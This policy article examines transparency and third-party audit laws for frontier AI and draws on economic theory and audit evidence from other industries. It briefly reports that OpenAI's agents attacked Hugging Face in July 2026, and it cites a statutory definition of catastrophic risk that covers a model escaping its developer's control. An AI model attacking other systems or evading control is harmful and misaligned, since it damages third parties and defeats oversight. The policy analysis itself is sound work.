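# Third-Party Audits and Public Disclosure for Frontier AI: What Transparency Mandates Can and Cannot Show

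## What audits and disclosure rules are, and which laws now require them

A transparency mandate is a legal duty to publish information about an AI model or its developer, or to report it to an authority. In a third-party audit, a body outside the company compares the company's claims, systems or practices with stated criteria and gives an opinion. Several governments have now imposed one or both by law on developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models near the limit of current capability, such as the largest from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Both address the problem that developers know most of the facts about their models, while customers, the public and the state know few.

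Suppose a developer releases a model with a system card, the document in which it reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The card states that a filter screens every conversation for requests to help make a biological weapon. Anyone can type in forbidden requests and watch the model refuse them, but the model may have refused because of its own training, with the filter off. The filter may also run in the consumer app but not on the service that business customers use, and a refusal today is no evidence that the filter was on earlier. The configuration files and server logs that would show when and where the filter ran belong to the developer.

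### Evaluation, verification, audit, disclosure and incident report

People in the field use the terms for outside checking loosely. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington nonprofit, uses "third-party assessment" to cover all outside work to assess, evaluate, audit or verify a model. It helps to distinguish these activities because each would reveal something different about the filter.

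An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, or how it behaves, under stated conditions. An assessor (any outside person or body that examines a model or developer) might send a model 500 requests for help with a pathogen and find that it answers 3. The resulting rate of 0.6% applies to those requests, that version of the product and that day. It doesn't show whether a filter or the model's training caused the refusals.

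Verification is narrower and checks whether a specific claim by the developer is true, for instance that the filter ran on all traffic from March to May. The assessor compares the claim with the logs and answers yes or no, but a yes does not show whether the filter catches anything.

Before an audit can begin, someone must choose the criteria. These could be the developer's own safety rules, which might require that a filter always run and that a named manager approve any exception. The auditor samples the records, interviews staff and gives an opinion on whether the company followed its rules over the year. This work usually includes some verification and may include evaluations, but the result is a judgement against the chosen criteria, so a company with lax rules can pass easily.

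Public disclosure is what the developer itself publishes, here the sentence in the system card, which nobody outside the company has checked. A legislature can still punish lying. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation). The ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a company that had good grounds to believe its filter was running might have broken no rule by publishing the claim.

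Finally, an incident report is a notice to an authority that something specific went wrong. If a faulty update turned the filter off for six hours, the developer would have to report it only if the statute defined that as an incident. Under SB 53, a lapse that harmed nobody would probably not count.

### Who checks, and with what access

Developers do most of the checking themselves. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, but it sets no minimum level of third-party involvement.

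A developer can also hire a firm or a nonprofit. Lawmakers have focused on the terms of payment. California's SB 813, a 2026 law on bodies that assess AI risk, lets these bodies charge the companies they assess market-rate fees, but not fees that depend on the result (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, would also ban contingent fees and would bar the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Under both schemes, the developer may still choose and pay its assessor.

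An outsider with no tie to the developer, such as a university group or a newspaper, avoids that problem but normally gets only the product that everyone else gets. Organisations in between often have less obvious ties. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, SB 813's author, METR used about $400,000 of free model credits from OpenAI and worked with a model from the same family as the attackers. Both facts show how hard it is to examine a frontier developer without relying on it for something, though neither shows that METR softened its findings.

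Assessors commonly describe access in levels. At the lowest level, black-box access, the assessor can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) and its internal activations (the values it computes while producing an answer). The broadest access also includes internal documents, logs and the right to question staff.

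These rungs differ greatly in how useful they are for checking the filter. With black-box access, an auditor can measure a refusal rate. If the developer also supplies a copy of the model without the filter, the auditor can compare the two copies' refusal rates to measure how much the filter adds, but not whether it ran for paying customers. The weights don't help, because the filter is a separate program. The logs and the engineer who was on duty can provide direct evidence of whether the filter ran. The image of a ladder is therefore a little misleading, because a researcher with full white-box access may know less about a company's conduct than an accountant who has its change records.

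The FRONTIER Act would give auditors the highest level of access. A developer would have to give its auditor timely access to all records, personnel, systems and other information reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of any redacted documents it had published. The developer could set security conditions, such as requiring review on its premises and limiting note-taking and copying. For the largest companies, the bill would add a second, government-licensed assessor, which would have to describe in its report any material limit on its access. Without that disclosure, readers could not tell whether the assessor had found no problems or had lacked the access to find them.

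### The laws and their thresholds

The American statutes define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. SB 53's threshold is more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. New York and Illinois use the same figure. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, only a handful of models exceeded that threshold in mid-2026. Analysts projected about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

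A second threshold is financial. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, including affiliates, and Illinois uses the same threshold. The federal FRONTIER Act would consider both revenue and spending over 36 months. Its large tier would cover developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, and its very large tier would cover those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent. A newcomer that had spent $2 billion on training and earned $60 million would therefore avoid California's heavier duties but fall under the federal ones.

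The safety duties in SB 53 are also limited to catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition does not cover biased hiring decisions or bad medical advice.

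SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to EPIC, a privacy nonprofit. New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with developer registration starting in November 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026) and *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (WXXI News, October 2026). Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026.

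Other California statutes have a different reach. AB 2013 concerns training data and has no compute threshold. It applies to developers of generative AI released since 2022 and available to Californians, according to the official digest reproduced by CalMatters. AB 1405 regulates auditors, according to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act sets its compute threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Article 51 presumes that general-purpose models above this threshold carry systemic risk, and the act also requires their providers to evaluate them and report serious incidents. The basic documentation duties in Article 53 apply to general-purpose models below the threshold as well.

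President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary document that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

| Law | Whom it covers | Publication | Report to an authority | Outside audit of developers | Applies from | Source |
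|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Developers above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Transparency report; safety framework if large | Incidents within 15 days; risk summaries, normally quarterly, if large | No | 1 January 2026 | AGORA |
| AB 2013, California | Developers of generative AI open to Californians | Training-data documentation | No | No | 1 January 2026 | CalMatters |
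| SB 813, California | Bodies that seek state designation as AI verifiers | State publishes its criteria | Yearly report by each designated body | Voluntary | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | GovBuddy |
| AB 1405, California | AI auditors | Public register of auditors | Auditors register with the state | No; sets rules for auditors | 1 January 2029 | CalMatters |
| RAISE Act, New York | Developers above 10^26 operations | Framework and transparency report | Incidents | No | 1 January 2027 | Mondaq; WXXI News |
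| SB 315, Illinois | Same lines as SB 53 | Framework, transparency report, audit summary | Incidents within 72 hours | Yearly, if large | 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits | Mondaq |
| AI Act, European Union | Providers of general-purpose models; more duties above 10^25 operations | Training-data summary | Serious incidents, for systemic-risk models | No general duty | 2 August 2025 | Articles 51 to 55 |
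| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Developers above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Framework, transparency report, redacted audit report | Incidents within 72 hours; risk summaries, normally quarterly, if large | Yearly, if large; a licensed assessor as well, if very large | A bill; framework and audits at the earliest one year after enactment | U.S. House of Representatives |
| White House Accord | Six signatory companies | No legal duty | No legal duty | Voluntary | Signed 29 September 2026 | Associated Press |

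Illinois has the only enacted law that requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor, and the requirement does not apply until 2028. Developers must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general can obtain the full report on request.

Publication and reporting requirements also inform different audiences. Under SB 53, the public can read developers' frameworks and transparency reports, though developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive passages if they describe and justify the removals. Incident reports and summaries of risks from models used only internally go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the statute exempts both from the public records law. Beginning in 2027, the public will get a yearly account of incidents, but it will be anonymised and aggregated, so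 it won't show that a named company ran a model without a filter for six hours, for example.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind this arrangement. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies gain the power to verify their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Verification is the less developed part of the arrangement. SB 53 gives the state reports to review, but it does not require developers to open their logs to an independent auditor.

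California's two newer laws prepare for such a role but do not create it. SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for independent verification organisations, and states explicitly that no developer need engage one. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary. A developer may still have a reason to use it, because in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows one of the standards the agency identifies counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, expects duties to follow, and told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit".

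The FRONTIER Act would go furthest. Its yearly compliance audit would check whether a developer followed its own framework, and for very large developers a licensed assessor would have to judge the harder question of whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a clause that would bar states from imposing new obligations on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the laws at issue. If Congress passed the bill in that form before 2028, the Illinois audit duty might never take effect. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two House committees. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI backed parts of the bill in September,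 the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for third-party assessment.

The thresholds for coverage are also provisional. In November 2026, Singer and colleagues still listed which companies the rules should cover as one of the choices California faces at the start of implementation. SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. In the law's findings, the legislature warns that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in future. Under the FRONTIER Act, the responsible official, an under secretary of commerce, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have to amend the act to cover those models.

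## The theory of compulsory disclosure and paid auditors

These laws all assume that developers would publish too little unless compelled. But according to a well-known argument in economics, under the right conditions every seller with something good to report will report it voluntarily, and buyers will correctly treat silence as bad news. The classic versions are in Grossman (1981), *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*.

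### Why firms might disclose without a law

Grossman illustrates this with a seller of boxes of apples. A box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and the buyer can't see inside. The seller knows the number and may withhold it but may not lie. If the seller says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that a seller who says nothing has an empty box.

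Suppose a market has many firms, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 100. Buyers pay one dollar per point of expected quality, and proving quality costs nothing. At first no firm discloses its quality, so buyers pay $50, the average, for any product. A firm of quality 80 loses $30 by not disclosing, so it discloses, as does every other firm above 50. The remaining firms now average 25, so buyers offer them only $25, and those between 25 and 50 disclose too. The average of those left falls to 12.5, then 6.25, and so on until nearly every firm has disclosed. Economists call this process unravelling. In this market, a law requiring disclosure would reveal almost nothing more.

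If disclosure costs each firm 10 and buyers initially pay 50 for a silent firm's product, only firms with quality above 60 gain by disclosing. The remaining silent firms average 30, so buyers pay 30 for their products, and firms above 40 now disclose too. The cut-off keeps falling, to 30, then 25, and settles at 20. Firms below 20 stay silent and average 10, and a firm at exactly 20 ends up with 10 whether or not it discloses. In general, the cut-off *t* solves *t* − *c* = *t*/2, where *c* is the cost of disclosure, so *t* = 2*c*. Each extra dollar of cost therefore raises the quality below which firms stay silent by two points.

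The silence of some firms does not by itself justify a mandate. According to the survey *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), Boyan Jovanovic concluded in 1982 that compulsory disclosure is socially excessive when cost is the only reason for silence. In the example, a mandate would make the bottom fifth of firms spend 10 each on disclosure. Buyers would then pay each of these firms its true quality instead of 10, but the total would stay the same because their average quality is 10. The money spent on disclosure would be wasted unless buyers used the information to choose better or firms responded by improving.

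### How well AI developers fit the assumptions

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind unravelling, and frontier AI strains most of them.

Grossman limits his result to claims that a third party can check cheaply after the sale, such as the weight of a diamond. A score on a public test partly meets this condition because outsiders can rerun the test, but they cannot easily check a claim that a filter ran on all traffic. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, note that querying a model cannot reveal whether people consented to the use of their data in training. If a careless developer can safely make the same statement as a careful one, the statement does not distinguish them, and the careful developer gains little by making it.

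In Grossman's account, a seller can offer a warranty when buyers can't check its claims. A carmaker can't easily prove that it builds cars well, but it can promise to pay if one breaks down, and buyers have reason to suspect a car sold with less than full cover. AI developers could offer warranties against, say, errors in a customer's invoices. Warranties would work badly for the catastrophic harms that SB 53 addresses, because the victims may not be customers and the developer may not have the money to pay them.

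Buyers must also draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game in which one player could reveal a fact to another or withhold it. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many of the players on the receiving end were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A bank's procurement office may well do better than a laboratory subject, but even professional buyers get little feedback on safeguards against rare disasters.

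Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the seller's facts, in which case the seller reports the most favourable ones. A developer that ran 40 safety tests would show the best 5 to a reader with time for only 5. A sceptical reader would assume that the other 35 results were no better than the worst one shown, but only if they knew that there were 40 tests. Milgrom assumes that the buyer knows the total and leaves open what happens when the buyer doesn't. Readers of AI disclosures realistically won't know the total, so a rule that made developers list every test they ran would help.

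The firm must also know its own quality. Dye (1985) modelled what happens when some firms don't, and *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) builds on that model. Suppose one firm in ten has never measured its quality. Such firms have nothing to disclose and are no worse than average, so bad firms can stay silent and pass for one of them. In the earlier example with free disclosure, the cut-off rises from zero to about 24. If half the firms don't know their quality, it rises to about 41. The condition doesn't fully hold for AI developers, who know more about their models than anyone else does but are still surprised by them.

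Dranove and Jin describe economic models in which a duty to publish findings leads firms to look for fewer of them, as when a drug company limits its studies of side effects. A mandate that requires AI developers to publish test results, but not to run tests, gives them a similar incentive to test less. The EU's AI Act partly avoids this problem by requiring providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them.

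The assumption that buyers pay more for each improvement in quality may be the one that fits frontier AI worst. A law firm that licenses a model to review contracts gains almost nothing when the model refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen. The firm might even prefer a weaker filter that blocks fewer legitimate requests. If customers don't pay for safety that mainly protects other people, developers have no commercial reason to prove they have it, even when those customers are sceptical and well informed. This is a better argument for compulsory disclosure than buyers' naivety, because educating buyers would not remove the problem.

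Competition among a few large firms can also discourage disclosure. Hotz and Xiao (2006) show in *Strategic Information Disclosure* that both good and bad firms may withhold information they could reveal for free, if revealing it would make customers more willing to switch and so start a price war. Dranove and Jin add that even the maker of a less harmful cigarette brand had reason to hide the long-term harm of smoking, because the news would reduce demand for every brand. A developer with evidence of a danger common to all frontier models would have a similar reason to withhold it.

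### Effort moves to whatever is measured

A mandate that gets firms to disclose information also changes what they work on. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the general problem in 1991 with a model of a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If work on one task makes work on the others harder, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the rest, and the employer may do better to pay a flat wage. Dranove and Jin report a version of this problem in disclosure, in which firms invest in the dimension of quality they must disclose and cut back on others, which may leave customers worse off.

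A safety team might have 100 hours a week to divide between a refusal test, whose score the company must publish by law, and monitoring of the company's internal use of its models, which outsiders never see. If each activity reduces risk by the square root of the hours spent on it, an even split gives about 7.1 units of protection from each, or 14.1 in total. Spending 90 hours on the test and 10 on monitoring would raise the protection from the test by a third, to 9.5, but lower the total to 12.6. The public would therefore see an improvement even though the company had become less safe.

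Average scores can have a similar effect. Dranove and Jin cite work suggesting that report cards can encourage health insurers to improve preventive services, which most members use, and to spend little on cancer care, which is expensive and which few need. A developer judged on its average refusal rate has the same reason to neglect rare and difficult attacks.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes deep outside audits of AI companies. Auditors would choose their own metrics and examine the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally. Because companies couldn't predict the tests, they couldn't prepare for them so narrowly. But if every auditor picks different tests, readers can't compare companies, which is one of the main reasons to require disclosure.

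### Auditors chosen and paid by the companies they audit

An auditor also has to be willing to report bad news about a client. Suppose a developer pays its auditor $2 million a year and would keep the auditor for five more years, but would leave after an adverse opinion. Suppose a lenient opinion has a 5% chance of being exposed, which would cost the auditor $100 million in other business. An honest adverse opinion would then cost the auditor $10 million in lost fees, while a lenient one would cost $5 million on average, so the auditor would be better off financially being lenient. If the chance of exposure were 15%, leniency would cost $15 million on average, and the auditor would be better off being honest.

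Reputation can therefore keep an auditor honest, but only if exposure is likely enough and the auditor has enough other business to lose. Dranove and Jin describe models of credit-rating agencies in which reputation works only when agencies earn a large share of their income from rating simple assets, and ratings are more likely to be inflated when more investors take them at face value. AI auditors seem unlikely to meet either condition. Few companies build frontier models, so one client may supply much of an auditor's income, and a weak safeguard may go unnoticed for years. The bans on result-dependent fees in SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act don't remove the incentive to please clients, because a favorable opinion can still help an auditor get its contract renewed.

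Competition between auditors can bias the published record even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a company deserves a score of 50, and each auditor independently reports 40, 50 or 60 with equal probability. If the company commissions three audits and publishes only the best, the published score will average about 57. A public register of every audit commissioned would expose this practice.

The certifier's interests can also limit what the market learns. In Asseyer and Weksler's model, a profit-maximising certifier designs its service so that some sellers learn their quality and others don't, which leaves the market partly uninformed. A regulator who wanted maximum transparency would choose a less precise test, because more sellers would get certified and buyers could infer more from the absence of a certificate. For AI, this counts against putting all the effort into a very deep voluntary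 audit that few developers would accept.

Stahl and Strausz (2017) compare certificates bought by sellers with certificates bought by buyers and find that payment by the seller is consistent with greater transparency. One advantage is that buyers can count a missing certificate against the seller. This is an argument for letting companies commission audits rather than making someone else pay, but it doesn't settle whether an auditor who depends on the company will stay honest.

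Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and take cooling-off periods between jobs in industry and auditing. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors and propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Disclosing ties is the least expensive of these measures and probably the weakest. Dranove and Jin cite research in which people didn't discount advice enough when the adviser had a conflict of interest, and advisers who had disclosed a conflict could feel freer to exaggerate. A body that assigned auditors and paid them from a common fund would more directly address the incentive to please a paying client, and economists have tested such arrangements in other industries.

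### The case for compulsion

The simplest argument for a mandate is that it could make developers' results comparable. If one developer reports refusals on 500 prompts of its own and another on a different 200, nobody can rank them, and neither has much reason to adopt a format in which it looks worse. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, argues that greater transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust in an industry that has not settled on its own norms. The best objection is that a common format is useful only if the tests are valid, and the same report says that AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. Still, a law can require developers to state how many prompts they used, which version of the model they tested and what they counted as a failure, and readers could compare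 those facts even where they couldn't compare the scores.

Grossman was otherwise doubtful about disclosure laws, but he conceded that they appear to help when a buyer "literally has no idea of what to ask". His example is a house sale, where reporting known defects is cheaper for the seller than certifying that everything works. Buyers of frontier models are in much the same position. He also warned that under broad disclosure duties, sellers who fear lawsuits disclose so much that buyers can no longer find the important facts. A short list of required facts would reduce that danger but would miss whatever the legislature failed to foresee.

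Deterrence is another argument for compulsory disclosure. A ban on false statements, such as SB 53's, is easier to enforce when prosecutors can compare a company's conduct with its published commitments. Shen and colleagues object that there is often an "enforcement gap", since authorities may depend on complaints from data workers or vendors who happen to know the truth. That is a good reason to add audits and the whistleblower protections that Bommasani and colleagues recommend, but not to drop the disclosure duty, because prosecutors would then have even less evidence.

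Brundage and colleagues also stress the needs of investors and insurers. An insurer can't price a policy sensibly without knowing which safeguards exist, and a court deciding whether a developer was negligent needs a record of what the developer knew. Companies raising money have a motive to exaggerate how capable and how safe their models are, and American law has required public companies to file audited annual accounts since 1934. Many insurers and large investors can demand an audit by contract without a legal mandate, but the people who would suffer from a cyberattack or a pathogen have no contract with the developer through which to demand one.

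### The case against compulsion

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, raises trade secrets and free speech in its lawsuit against California over AB 2013. The trade-secret objection has substance, because a detailed list of data sources could save a competitor months of work. A full description of a safeguard could likewise show an attacker how to get round it. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential, and they treat this as a reason for audits instead of publication alone. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential acquirers and penetration testers (specialists hired to break into a system). Part of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a nondisclosure agreement. The public would then see only the conclusions, so it would matter all the more who chose and paid the auditor.

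Compliance costs fall hardest on smaller firms. A $5 million cost is 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million but 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion, so large incumbents may have reason to welcome it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps rivals out. Bommasani and colleagues, who favour transparency, also warn that states need to harmonise their rules to limit the burden on developers. Revenue thresholds such as SB 53's partly address this problem, but they don't help a company that has just crossed the threshold.

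Because the science of measuring AI models is immature, a statute that names a particular test may preserve it long after researchers have found a better one, and companies will have learned to pass it by then. Bommasani and colleagues reply that governments should favour policies that generate evidence, since waiting for a mature science would leave researchers without the data they need to build one. This argument is persuasive for duties to report methods and incidents, but much less so for a rule that a model must reach a certain score.

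Disclosure may also reassure people falsely. Shen and colleagues compare training-data summaries with nutrition labels and cite earlier critics who warned that transparency can give an illusion of change. In the unravelling model, a developer's silence before a mandate is a warning to anyone who notices it. Once every developer must publish something, that warning disappears even if the documents contain very little, so people could be reassured without good reason. Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by assurance level, meaning how much confidence the auditor's access and methods justify, and withdrawing findings once their assumptions no longer hold. Grades would help insurers and regulators more than the public, because few people would learn the scale.

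The free-speech objection, which in the United States rests on the First Amendment, is that the state may not force a company to speak. Since the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*, American courts have been more tolerant of rules that make a business state plain facts about its product. A duty to publish the dates when a developer collected its data fits that description fairly well, but a duty to describe how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe is more open to challenge, because the company must give a judgement on a disputed question. Legislators can reduce the legal risk by requiring only plain facts, but this leaves out the company's judgement of its own risks, which is often what the public most wants to know.

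## What audits and public reporting achieved in other industries

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on auditors whom the audited company neither picks nor pays. It reports a two-year randomised trial run with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

### Changing who picks and pays the auditor

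Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to undergo a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, subject to several safeguards. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

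The researchers randomly chose about half of the 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to the rule and moved them to a new system. A lottery assigned each plant its auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

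The colleges also measured a sample of plants still under the old system and found widespread false reporting. The legal limit for particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit, but 59% of the colleges' back-checks exceeded it. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. The auditors were apparently writing down numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

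Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at plants assigned to them by lottery than at plants that had hired them. This is strong evidence that the incentives caused the false reports, rather than Gujarat simply having dishonest auditors. But the reform did not end the problem. Auditors in the new system still put 39% of particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in back-checks.

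Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), mostly because of cleaner wastewater. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that figure, which drops to 0.14 if the highest half-percent of readings are capped. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, but under 10% of the time when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

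Because Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, the trial can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers had no randomised comparison for it. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a bribe, and without the lottery, auditors known for leniency would still win clients. The trial therefore gives little support to reforms that adopt only one part, such as a ban on fees that depend on the result.

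The new auditors also didn't get more plants to file audits. In a typical year, about 30% of plants in each group filed none, although the official penalty was closure. There were signs that the plants that filed nothing under the old system included especially dirty ones.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the effect could fade if the people doing the back-checks began colluding with auditors, and that a two-year trial might be too short to reveal such collusion.

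### Published numbers that companies can influence

Honest measurements can still mislead if the organisation being measured can choose the cases. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania did so in November 1992. Both also published rates for individual surgeons. They adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient can see things that the state's database does not record.

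Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 patients who each have a 2% chance of dying and 10 frailer patients who each have a 20% chance, and the state's records don't show which patients are frail. On average, 3.8 of the 100 die. If the surgeon turns away the 10 frail patients, the published death rate falls from 3.8% to 2% on average. But if those patients each have a 30% chance of dying without surgery, average deaths among the original 100 rise to 4.8.

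Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this pattern in records from Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. The records covered about 1.77 million heart attack patients and 970,000 bypass patients from 1987 to 1994. The study compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states over the same years. The heart attack patients were important because hospitals can choose whom to operate on but have little control over who arrives with a heart attack.

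Surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania shifted towards healthier patients. Dranove and colleagues measured patients' earlier health by hospital spending on their care in the previous year. Between 1990 and 1994, that spending fell by 7% for bypass patients in the two states but stayed flat for those elsewhere. Among heart attack patients, it rose by similar amounts in both groups of states. In an earlier survey that the researchers cite, 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

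Sicker patients did worse as a result. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital during the previous year, the rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from around 9%. Their death rate rose in one version of the analysis but not clearly in the other. Healthier patients had more bypass operations and gained little from them. Someone who looked only at bypass patients would have concluded that the policy was a success, because their death rate within a year fell by about one percentage point. Earlier studies of New York looked only at patients who had surgery, and they found large improvements in care.

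The report cards had some benefits too. Teaching hospitals took more of the sickest patients, which suggests that patients and hospitals were better matched. The study covers at most the first four years of publication, and hospitals might have improved their surgery later. Its method assumes that nothing else made patients in the two states do worse, but the harm to sicker patients still appeared when the researchers compared New York and Pennsylvania only with three neighbouring states. Dranove and colleagues suggest that states could reduce selection by reporting results for everyone with an illness, since hospitals can't easily choose that group.

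California gave companies testing self-driving cars even more control over their published numbers. Beginning with reports released in 2016, companies had to tell the state each year how often their cars' autonomous mode disengaged because the technology failed or because the test driver had to take over for safety. The regulator chose this definition to exclude routine takeovers, but each company had to decide which takeovers had been necessary for safety.

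Google's first report on its self-driving cars, for September 2014 to November 2015, listed 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles. In 69 of them, the driver had to take over for safety. Google replayed events in a simulator to judge what the car would have done, and concluded that it would have hit something in 13 cases. Another company could have used different criteria for what to count and reported a very different number for the same drives.

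The rates were also hard to compare because companies chose their own roads. In their 2019 filings, the Chinese company Baidu reported 6 disengagements in about 108,000 miles, while Waymo, the successor to Google's self-driving project, reported 110 in about 1.45 million. Baidu averaged about 18,000 miles per disengagement and Waymo about 13,000, but this did not show that Baidu's cars were better. A company could improve its score by driving on quieter streets. It could also tell its drivers to intervene less readily, which would make the tests more dangerous.

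The state could withdraw a permit from a company that failed to report, but that power did not make the counts comparable. An independent auditor could have checked a company's count against its driving logs only if the state had first defined what to count.

### When silence might be legal

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, post the results on their websites and notify applicants about the tool. Employers could decide for themselves whether the law applied to them. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers as a job seeker would, and found that only 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice.

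The students found no audit for about 95% of the 391 employers, but the study can't show how many of those employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives that score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would have to publish an audit, depending on how each described its hiring process. Some employers may have used no such tool, and others may have posted an audit where the students couldn't find it. The headline of Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) suggests that the law may also have put some employers off the tools.

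The researchers call this situation "null compliance". They could count the employers that complied but not the ones that broke the law.

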